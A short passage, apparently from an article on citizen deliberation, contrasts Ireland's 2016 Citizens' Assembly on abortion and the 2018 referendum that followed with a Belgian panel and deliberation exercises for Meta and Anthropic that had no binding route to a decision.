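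Deliberation has had much more influence where politicians agreed in advance to respond to it. Ireland's parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people in 2016 and asked it to consider the constitutional ban on abortion. The members recommended removing the ban, a parliamentary committee took up their report, and voters approved the change by about two to one in a 2018 referendum. Neither the Belgian panel nor the exercises for Meta and Anthropic gave participants a comparable route to a binding decision.
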